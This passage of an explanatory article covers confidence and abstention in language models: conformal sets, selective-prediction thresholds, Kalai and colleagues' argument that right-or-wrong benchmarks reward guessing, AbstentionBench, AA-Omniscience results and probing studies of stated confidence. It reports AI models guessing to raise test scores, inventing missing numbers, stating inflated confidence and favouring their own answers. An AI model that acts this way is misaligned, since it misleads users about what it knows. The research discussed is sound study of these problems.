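Changing the temperature can change which answers are in the set, even though the model has learned nothing new. In the earlier multiple-choice example, the model gave 60% to B and 25% to C, and the cut-off admitted any option with at least 15%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. B rises to 83% and C falls to 14%, so C drops out of the set even if it is the right answer.

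Doula and Mühlhäuser tried 12 combinations of settings on eight small language models. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, they fixed the model at a low temperature and heavy quantization and aimed for 90% coverage. When they ran the held-out examples with the same settings, coverage averaged 90.2%. With the other 11 combinations, it averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

The effect varied a lot between models and tests, and some mismatches made coverage too high instead. One safe solution is to find the cut-off for every combination of settings and use the highest, though this makes the sets larger. It also requires knowing the possible settings in advance, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may not know when those settings change.

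### A guarantee about the procedure

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee comes from the procedure and doesn't require the model's scores to reflect its reliability, so even random scores can satisfy it. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so "90%" is often the wrong number for a particular set. A set containing all four options of a multiple-choice question is certain to include the right one. If a fifth of questions get such a set and overall coverage is 90%, the smaller sets include the right answer only 87.5% of the time, and people will find those sets most useful. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes to catch this.

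For the chatbot's reply about two medicines, a developer could ask pharmacists to check several hundred earlier replies to similar questions, then use the results to set a cut-off score for deleting claims. The user would learn how often filtered replies of this kind contain a mistake. Only the score could indicate whether this reply is more doubtful than the others, so that information would depend on the language model or whatever else produced the score.

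## When should a model decline to answer?

A conformal set grows when the model is unsure. With selective prediction, the model instead gives one answer or none, depending on whether its confidence score reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe the result. The answer rate is the share of questions that the model answers, and

error rate = wrong answers / questions answered

Model B, one of the three imaginary models introduced earlier, has an error rate of 30% if it answers everything. With a threshold of 85%, it answers half the questions and its error rate falls to 10%. Model A gives every answer the same score, so any threshold keeps either all of its answers or none.

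Plotting the error rate against the answer rate for every possible threshold gives a curve. If the score separates correct answers from wrong ones well, the curve drops steeply as the model answers fewer questions. A useless score gives a flat curve, because the declined questions are a random sample.

### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with no answer. C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1970, in a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose a sorting machine reads addresses on envelopes. A misread address costs £2, and passing the envelope to a clerk costs 20p. If the machine has a chance p of being right, relying on its reading costs (1 − p) × £2 on average, which is less than 20p only when p is above 90%. In general, the model should answer if

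p > 1 − (cost of declining / cost of an error)

No other rule has a lower average cost, provided that p is the true probability.

The rule also shows why removing the last few errors means losing so many right answers. When a model declines more borderline questions, each error it prevents loses 1.5 right answers at a threshold of 60%, nine at 90%, and 99 at 99%.

A wrong answer to the question about two medicines could put someone in hospital, while declining might only mean that they have to call a pharmacist. If the error is 100 times as bad as declining, the confidence threshold for answering should be 99%. But a developer rarely knows how bad each outcome would be, and declining is much worse for someone who has no pharmacist to call.

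Chow's rule compares the stated confidence with a fixed number, so it needs calibration. The overconfident Model C answers everything at a threshold of 85%, so its error rate stays at 30%. Raising its threshold to 95% gives the same result as Model B, because the two models rank their answers in the same order. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so discrimination is enough if the user can choose the threshold using examples whose answers have been checked.

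### Setting the threshold by error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the question of costs. Their user chooses a maximum error rate, such as 1%, and a small chance δ of exceeding it. The method then looks for the threshold that meets this target with the highest answer rate:

1. Sort a set of examples with known answers by the model's confidence, and start with a threshold in the middle.
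2. Count the errors among the examples above the threshold, and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. With 1,000 examples, this takes ten rounds.

The upper limit allows for luck. If k of the n examples above the threshold are wrong, the limit is the value of b that solves

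Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / number of rounds

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. Suppose δ is 5%, so that each of ten rounds gets 0.5%, and 10 of the 500 examples above the threshold are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit is just over 4%. Dividing δ by the number of rounds is necessary because every threshold tried is another chance to get a flattering result.

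Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with δ set to 0.1%. They used about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to check it:

| Target error rate | Answer rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| None (answer everything) | 100% | 6.5% |

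Declining to classify about a fifth of the images cut the error rate to a seventh of what it had been. The confidence score was the highest probability that the network gave to any kind of object. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the method uses only the order of these scores, so it doesn't matter here that some researchers object to treating them as true probabilities.

A better confidence score leads to fewer errors at a given answer rate. On ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 kinds of object, the same simple score gave an error rate of 10% when the network answered 60% of the time. A more elaborate score, based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, gave more than 20% at the same answer rate.

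*Learn then Test* (2021) controls the same error rate by treating the choice of threshold as a statistical test. As with conformal prediction, both bounds hold only on average across questions, and only if new questions resemble the checked examples.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Language models could also decline to answer, but they often don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

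Pre-training is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. According to the paper, three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, the way developers measure progress discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

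Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One declines the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right and 30 wrong, so it scores 70 and ranks higher on the leaderboard despite its 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in the question itself, and marking as follows:

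- a right answer gets 1 point
- "I don't know" gets 0
- an error loses t/(1 − t) points

A model whose answer has a chance p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points, which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper's text prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so answering pays. At 70% the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so declining is better. At exactly 75% the two are equal. Under this marking, the cautious model above still scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 70 − 90 = −20.

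This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t) points, so the ratio of the first loss to the second is 1 − t and the confidence threshold for answering is t.

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. Running the same questions at several thresholds shows more about its confidence. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. An evaluator can check this from the model's answers, without asking it for a percentage.

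### Objections to the argument

The proof is about what would maximise a test score. It doesn't show that tests cause real models to guess, and the paper reports no experiment in which changing the marking made a model guess less.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the link. It tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on chosen examples and on human preferences mostly made the model better at declining questions that have no answer. The final stage, which rewarded correct answers on mathematics and other checkable tasks, made it worse at this. We would expect this pattern if rewarding right answers teaches models to guess, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

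Kalai and colleagues argue that giving models search engines won't solve the problem, because searches sometimes fail and ordinary marking still rewards a guess when they do. Searching also doesn't fix errors in counting or arithmetic.

Others may find the categories too crude. A biography can contain one small error or ten serious ones, and a good reply to an unclear question might be a hedge or a request for clarification. Kalai and colleagues call their own three categories "a false trichotomy" but argue that three are better than two. They also concede that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, which differs between users. Stating a threshold at least gives every model the same rule, even if the number is arbitrary.

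Chatbot users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows the rule perfectly in tests could still guess in conversation unless its developer also chooses a sensible default. Another difficulty is that no marking scheme can give a model a confidence score that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Model A lacks such a score, so at a threshold of 75% its best strategy would be to decline all 100 questions, including the 70 it would have got right.

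### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko and colleagues studied a different reason for declining, which is that some questions can't be answered as asked. Suppose someone's dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and they ask how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The model can't give the right dose even if it knows everything about the drug. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details, and others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, or ask something nobody knows.

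The main measure was the share of these questions to which the model gave no definite answer. It ranged from nearly all on a set of questions with famously unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical cases with missing information. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Another language model classified which replies counted as declining, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

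Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long chains of working before it answers, made the problem worse. The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average. They declined less often even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. When the team deleted the background from mathematics problems and left only the final question, the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

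Giving one of these models more room to reason, from 512 tokens up to 4,096, made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining when it should. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The chains of reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognize when a problem is unsolvable but still fail to decline it.

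A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to hold back made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often when they should, without making them decline many more answerable questions. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how today's assistants behave.

### How often do current assistants decline?

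For newer models, the best public evidence comes from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The model has no access to search, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Its net score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

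This is the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose with t = 0.5, except that the instructions don't state the penalty. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and questions the model declined to answer.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead because it answered more questions correctly, although The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives its hallucination rate as 88%.

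A year later the leading scores are far higher, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest of all, at 4%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% on the earlier questions. Removing easy questions can hardly explain so large a drop, so Google's models probably decline much more often now.

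The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models behave. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right, the highest accuracy on the board, so a net score of 46 means that about 22% of its answers are wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score and hallucination rate together imply that about 59% are right and 5% wrong:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
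| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 36% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | 2 | 44 |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, perhaps partly by guessing, but Gemini 4 Carbon makes less than a quarter as many errors. Which model is better depends on how much an error would harm the user. Fable 5.1 would rank first on an ordinary accuracy test but fall far behind on a test with a 75% threshold.

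OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with a score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but the company changed it to 2% within hours. The same edit lowered the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing the figures afterwards. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate.

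Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. It gave more right answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 (57 on the benchmark's usual scale), slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

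A nearly unchanged net score means that right and wrong answers increased by about the same number. Overall, the change resembles answering extra questions with a 50% chance of being right, the point at which answering and declining have the same expected score under this marking. With a 3-point penalty for each error, the same change would have lowered the score noticeably. On an ordinary accuracy test, the score would have risen.

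Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream rankings to include tests that penalise errors, and AA-Omniscience has at least entered one. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's general index added the test and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer.

### How declining can flatter a model

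An error rate means little without the answer rate. A model that answers only the ten easiest questions in a hundred, and gets them all right, has an error rate of zero. On the earlier AA-Omniscience board, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, which for so small a model would be most of the test.

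The hallucination rate is also easy to misread because it excludes the questions the model got right. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions (26% of the remaining 84%). Fable 5.1 also gave wrong answers to about 22% of the newer questions, but its hallucination rate works out at about 69%.

Net scores are harder to exploit, but they can still be exploited. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. None of those models came close to declining every question. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

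AbstentionBench has the opposite weakness. It counts a reply as declining if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, so a model that hedged every answer would get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues guard against this by including answerable questions and checking how often the model declined to answer them.

Two models can be compared fairly only when they answer the same share of questions. Suppose one model answers 40% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong, while another answers 90% and gets 10% wrong. If the second would get only 3% wrong when restricted to the 40% of questions where it is most confident, it is better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly, and its developer has chosen a lower confidence threshold for answering. Checking this requires a confidence score for every answer, so it can't be done for a model that only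 expresses uncertainty by answering "I don't know".

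## What is a language model reading when it states its confidence?

Researchers can get a confidence score for each answer from four sources: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, probes on the model's internal activations, and verbalized confidence. Software calculates the first three from the model's workings or its repeated output. The model writes verbalized confidence as text, one token at a time, like the rest of its reply. That text might reflect something inside the model that tracks accuracy, or it might only imitate how people talk about being sure.

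### How to get each score

Every answer already has token probabilities. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean, so that longer answers don't automatically score lower:

token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80% scores 71%. This is still the score of one particular wording, and many companies don't give users the probabilities.

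Agreement among repeated answers gets around the problem of wording. The software asks the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and measures how often they match. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first sort the replies into groups with the same meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The score is then

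semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

where, in the simplest version, p(g) is the share of replies in group g. Suppose a model gives ten replies about the capital of Australia. Six name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne, so the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten named Canberra it would be 0, even if no two used the same words. But it would also be 0 if all ten named Sydney, and ten replies cost ten times as much as one.

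A probe uses the model's activations, which are the thousands of numbers that the network computes at each of its layers for each token. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at one point, and fit a simple formula that predicts whether the model will be right:

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each one, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the model's current activations lie along that direction. Outsiders can't use such a probe on most commercial models because it requires access to the network's activations.

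Verbalized confidence needs only a prompt, so it works with any chatbot.

These sources can give very different signals about the same answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57% right but stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). A score based on the probabilities for its first token reached 0.701, and linear probes of its activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the stated confidence reflected almost none of it.

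(Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples. That figure counts how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key, so no user could get it from agreement alone.)

### The founding experiments

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, although replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened their calibration. For open questions, the team had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). This method worked better when the prompt also showed the model's other answers to the same question.

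The team also trained an extra output, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly before it proposed an answer. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) could still partly separate the arithmetic and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but it was poorly calibrated on them. Such an output might only learn which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that they were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's.

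In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a number or a word. The training examples were about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on problems of that type. They then tested it on different kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated numbers had a better Brier score (0.22) than a constant guess (0.34). On multiplication and division, the stated numbers did no better than the constant guess (about 0.15 for both), while the token probabilities scored better, at 0.10.

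By 2023 most people were using models trained on human preferences. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked several such models for an answer and a probability, without training them specially for the task. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, calibration error was 0.07 for the stated probability and 0.14 for what the paper calls the model's conditional probability. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered the error for the stated probability to 0.05.

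Because companies often withheld token probabilities, the team estimated them by sampling ten answers and grouping the equivalent ones. This measures agreement among the answers, so the result doesn't show an improvement over the token probabilities themselves. The improvement was also mostly in calibration. A measure of how well each score ranks answers for selective prediction rose only from 0.869 to 0.879 for ChatGPT and fell slightly for GPT-4, from 0.950 to 0.937.

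### The case for imitation

People constantly write that they are certain, or fairly sure, or only guessing. A model that learns to predict text can pick up which of these phrases usually follows which kind of answer, without learning anything about its own accuracy. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, hold this view: a model learns to sound as sure as people do, but not how often people who sound that sure turn out to be right. (They are arguing for a rival class of models, and all three list the same company, Duo Dimensio, as an affiliation.)

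*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) added phrases expressing certainty or doubt to trivia questions and found that models were less accurate after the confident phrases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign that stated confidence mimics the language of the training data. The experiment is weak evidence for that, since it changed the certainty in the question and didn't examine where the model's own stated confidence comes from.

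A more direct test traces stated confidence back to the training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For each answer, the software finds training examples that share words with the question and answer, and others that share words with the request for a confidence score. It then estimates each example's influence by checking whether training on it would push the model in the same direction as training on the stated confidence.

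If a model only imitates, generic text about confidence should have more influence than text about the topic. This was narrowly true for the 13-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues give a ratio of 0.78, which means that the topical example had more influence in about 44% of comparisons. For two smaller models, the figures were about 59% and 54%.

When Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation, the 13-billion-parameter model's ratio fell only slightly, to 0.75. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method detects little about why the model stated one number rather than another.

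*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) provides some indirect support for imitation. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with token probabilities, and for one model the correlation was clear on one set of questions and almost absent on another. This shows that the stated number isn't a copy of the token probabilities, though it could still come from some other internal signal.

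### The case for a readout

Lin and colleagues gave an early argument against having models imitate human confidence. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so a model that copied people would express high confidence on the arithmetic it got wrong. Their trained model remained moderately calibrated on new kinds of problem, and neither its token probabilities nor simple clues such as the size of the numbers could explain this.

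The best evidence now comes from experiments that change a model's activations and measure the effect on its stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence when asked or retrieves an assessment it has already made. The paper mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of Cacioli's model.

The order of the text makes this testable. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to confidence before anyone asked. The team tried this in several ways:

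- They calculated the average difference between activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added it at the line break. This is called steering. It raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. Doing the same at the next token had no effect.
- They copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence caused much less change.
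- They stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer just before it gave its rating. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When they blocked its view of the line break instead, up to 21% changed.

Blocking the line break made a difference only with a short prompt, perhaps because in a longer one the information had also reached other tokens. Together, the experiments still make a strong case that the model assesses its answer while writing it, stores the result just after the answer and retrieves it later. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

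The stored signal includes more than token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. But stated confidence was a slightly worse guide to accuracy than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

A second study found that models also use information of this kind to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded their token probabilities and stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with an added option to decline. In every model, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities. Steering Gemma towards high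 confidence made it decline less often.

Phrases about certainty that a model had merely copied would be unlikely to predict a separate decision in this way. The study calls stated confidence and token probabilities "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation", based on what the team could decode from the model's activations just before it answered.

### Where the accuracy signal gets lost

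Even if a model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, the model might not use that estimate when it states its confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times to find how often it was right, then trained one probe on the activations to predict this accuracy and another to predict stated confidence.

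Both probes worked on new questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation, and the confidence probe up to 85%. But the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. It shows only that the probes found no special link between accuracy and confidence, not that the network actively keeps them apart. A further test by Miao and Ungar is more convincing. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. It should have lost more if the stated confidence depended on the model's estimate of its own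 accuracy.

The similarity also depended on the prompt. With a second method of finding the directions, it was as high as +0.26 when the models rated their confidence without solving the problem, but as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. In that case, the direction associated with higher confidence pointed away from the one associated with accuracy. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that solves the problem first.

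They then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated number:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, and a separate set of questions is used to calibrate that estimate.
2. The software looks up how strongly it must steer the model to make it state that number on average.
3. It steers the model by that amount while the model rates its confidence, and leaves the problem-solving run alone.

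On a set of mathematics problems, steering reduced calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. This shows that the models' activations already contained useful information about accuracy. But the probe estimates accuracy from those activations, and steering only gets the model to state the estimate. A developer with access to the activations could show users the probe's estimate directly.

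These findings conflict less with the storage experiments than they seem to. Miao and Ungar used activations from before the model wrote an answer, while the storage experiments used activations from just after. Miao and Ungar also used smaller models. Finally, a stated confidence can faithfully reflect a stored assessment even if that assessment predicts accuracy only moderately well.

### More confident in its own answers

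A model's assessment of an answer depends partly on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* showed six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's, and had them rate their confidence in that answer. The content was the same in both cases, so a rating that reflected only accuracy would have been the same too.

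Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". The paper's headline claim of "up to 26%" comes from the last figure, which is an average over the six models. The largest gap for a single model was 46 points. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points, respectively.

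The researchers call this ownership bias. Chatbots' better-known tendency to agree with their users would have had the opposite effect, making the user's answers look better.

A model's choice of an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. The researchers removed this evidence by presenting each of the four options, one at a time, as the model's own answer. Only one option can be correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked, and to between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user. The bias towards the model's own answers also appeared on questions without listed options. Showing the model its answer as if the user had suggested it is a simple remedy that improved calibration without retraining.

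### The same answer can get a different score

Studies disagree about which source is best. Tian and colleagues (2023) favoured stated confidence, but Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found nearly the reverse on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, confidence expressed in words, and finally stated numbers.

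Differences in models and questions could explain some of this, but so could differences in how researchers take the measurements. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked right or wrong the same, and mainly changed the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities.

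When asked for the capital of France with no other instructions, a chat model may be more likely to start a full sentence than to write "Paris" on its own. When told to give only a short guess, it is much more likely to start with "Paris", even though its knowledge of France is the same.

| Score for the same answers | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after a bare question | 15% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
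| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 73% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | Not reported | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the token probabilities in the first row but worse than those in the second. The two token scores have the same average ECE, but they are mostly too low after a bare question and too high after the original prompt. Within individual combinations, changing the context shifted the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original difference of 0.304. It clearly reversed which score was better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations.

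Most of the change came from the instruction, so a study needs to report more than its use of "token probabilities". Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt, the rule for marking answers and a measure of discrimination alongside ECE. A developer who uses token probabilities to decide when a model should decline to answer also needs to set the threshold using the same prompt that will run for users.

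The stored assessment behind a model's stated confidence may partly measure how familiar an answer looks. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the models rated the reference spelling of a correct answer 11 points higher than another accepted form, but rated a correct answer only about 6 points higher than a plausible wrong one. They also rated their own wrong answers about 4 points higher than another model's, although nobody told them who had written each answer.

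### Why this question doesn't arise for pLDDT

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, comes from a small network that, like a probe, takes AlphaFold's internal representation of each residue as input. DeepMind trained this network only to predict measured error, so we don't need to ask whether the score imitates a confident biologist.

A language model produces its stated confidence number through the same output it uses for all its other text. Unless developers also train that output to predict the model's errors, any link between the number and the model's accuracy is a by-product of other training.

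The closest equivalents to pLDDT are P(IK) and Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe, both of which learned from records of which answers were right. If a chatbot were built this way, separate software could read its activations and display the estimate beside the reply, so the chatbot wouldn't need to write "I'm 90% sure" itself.

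## How accurate are the confidences that language models state?

When a language model states its confidence as a number, the number is usually too high, but the size of the error depends heavily on the questions. Michael and colleagues, who found 88% average confidence against 79% accuracy, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, meaning that they committed to a plan of analysis in advance. Averaged over the 11 models, the results for each set were:

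| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| School science | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Predicting lifespans | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Rating a supplied answer | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 84% | 59% | +25 |

(Weighting the sets by their number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, not 88% and 79%, but the gap is the same nine points.)

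The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too.

On the logic puzzles, which come from the US law school admission test, the models differed much more in accuracy than in stated confidence. Four models got at least 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Average accuracy was 96% in the first group and 37% in the second, while average confidence was 94% and 78%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 97% confidence and was right 97% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B stated 90% and was right 38% of the time.

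Not every model was overconfident. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on all four of the ordinary question sets. On reading comprehension, it stated 76% confidence and got 98% of the answers right.

The results for two of the sets need some caution. In the "supplied answer" set, the researchers wrote the prompt as if the model had given the answer itself, so the bias described earlier, towards a model's own answers, may have raised its confidence. The logic result covers only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions that every model answered in the required format. Across all the sets, they also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", although some of these may have been sensible expressions of doubt.

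### A test where the true probability is known

Most tests can only mark an answer right or wrong, but Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to give the true probability that each answer is correct. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which they will die and states the chance that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

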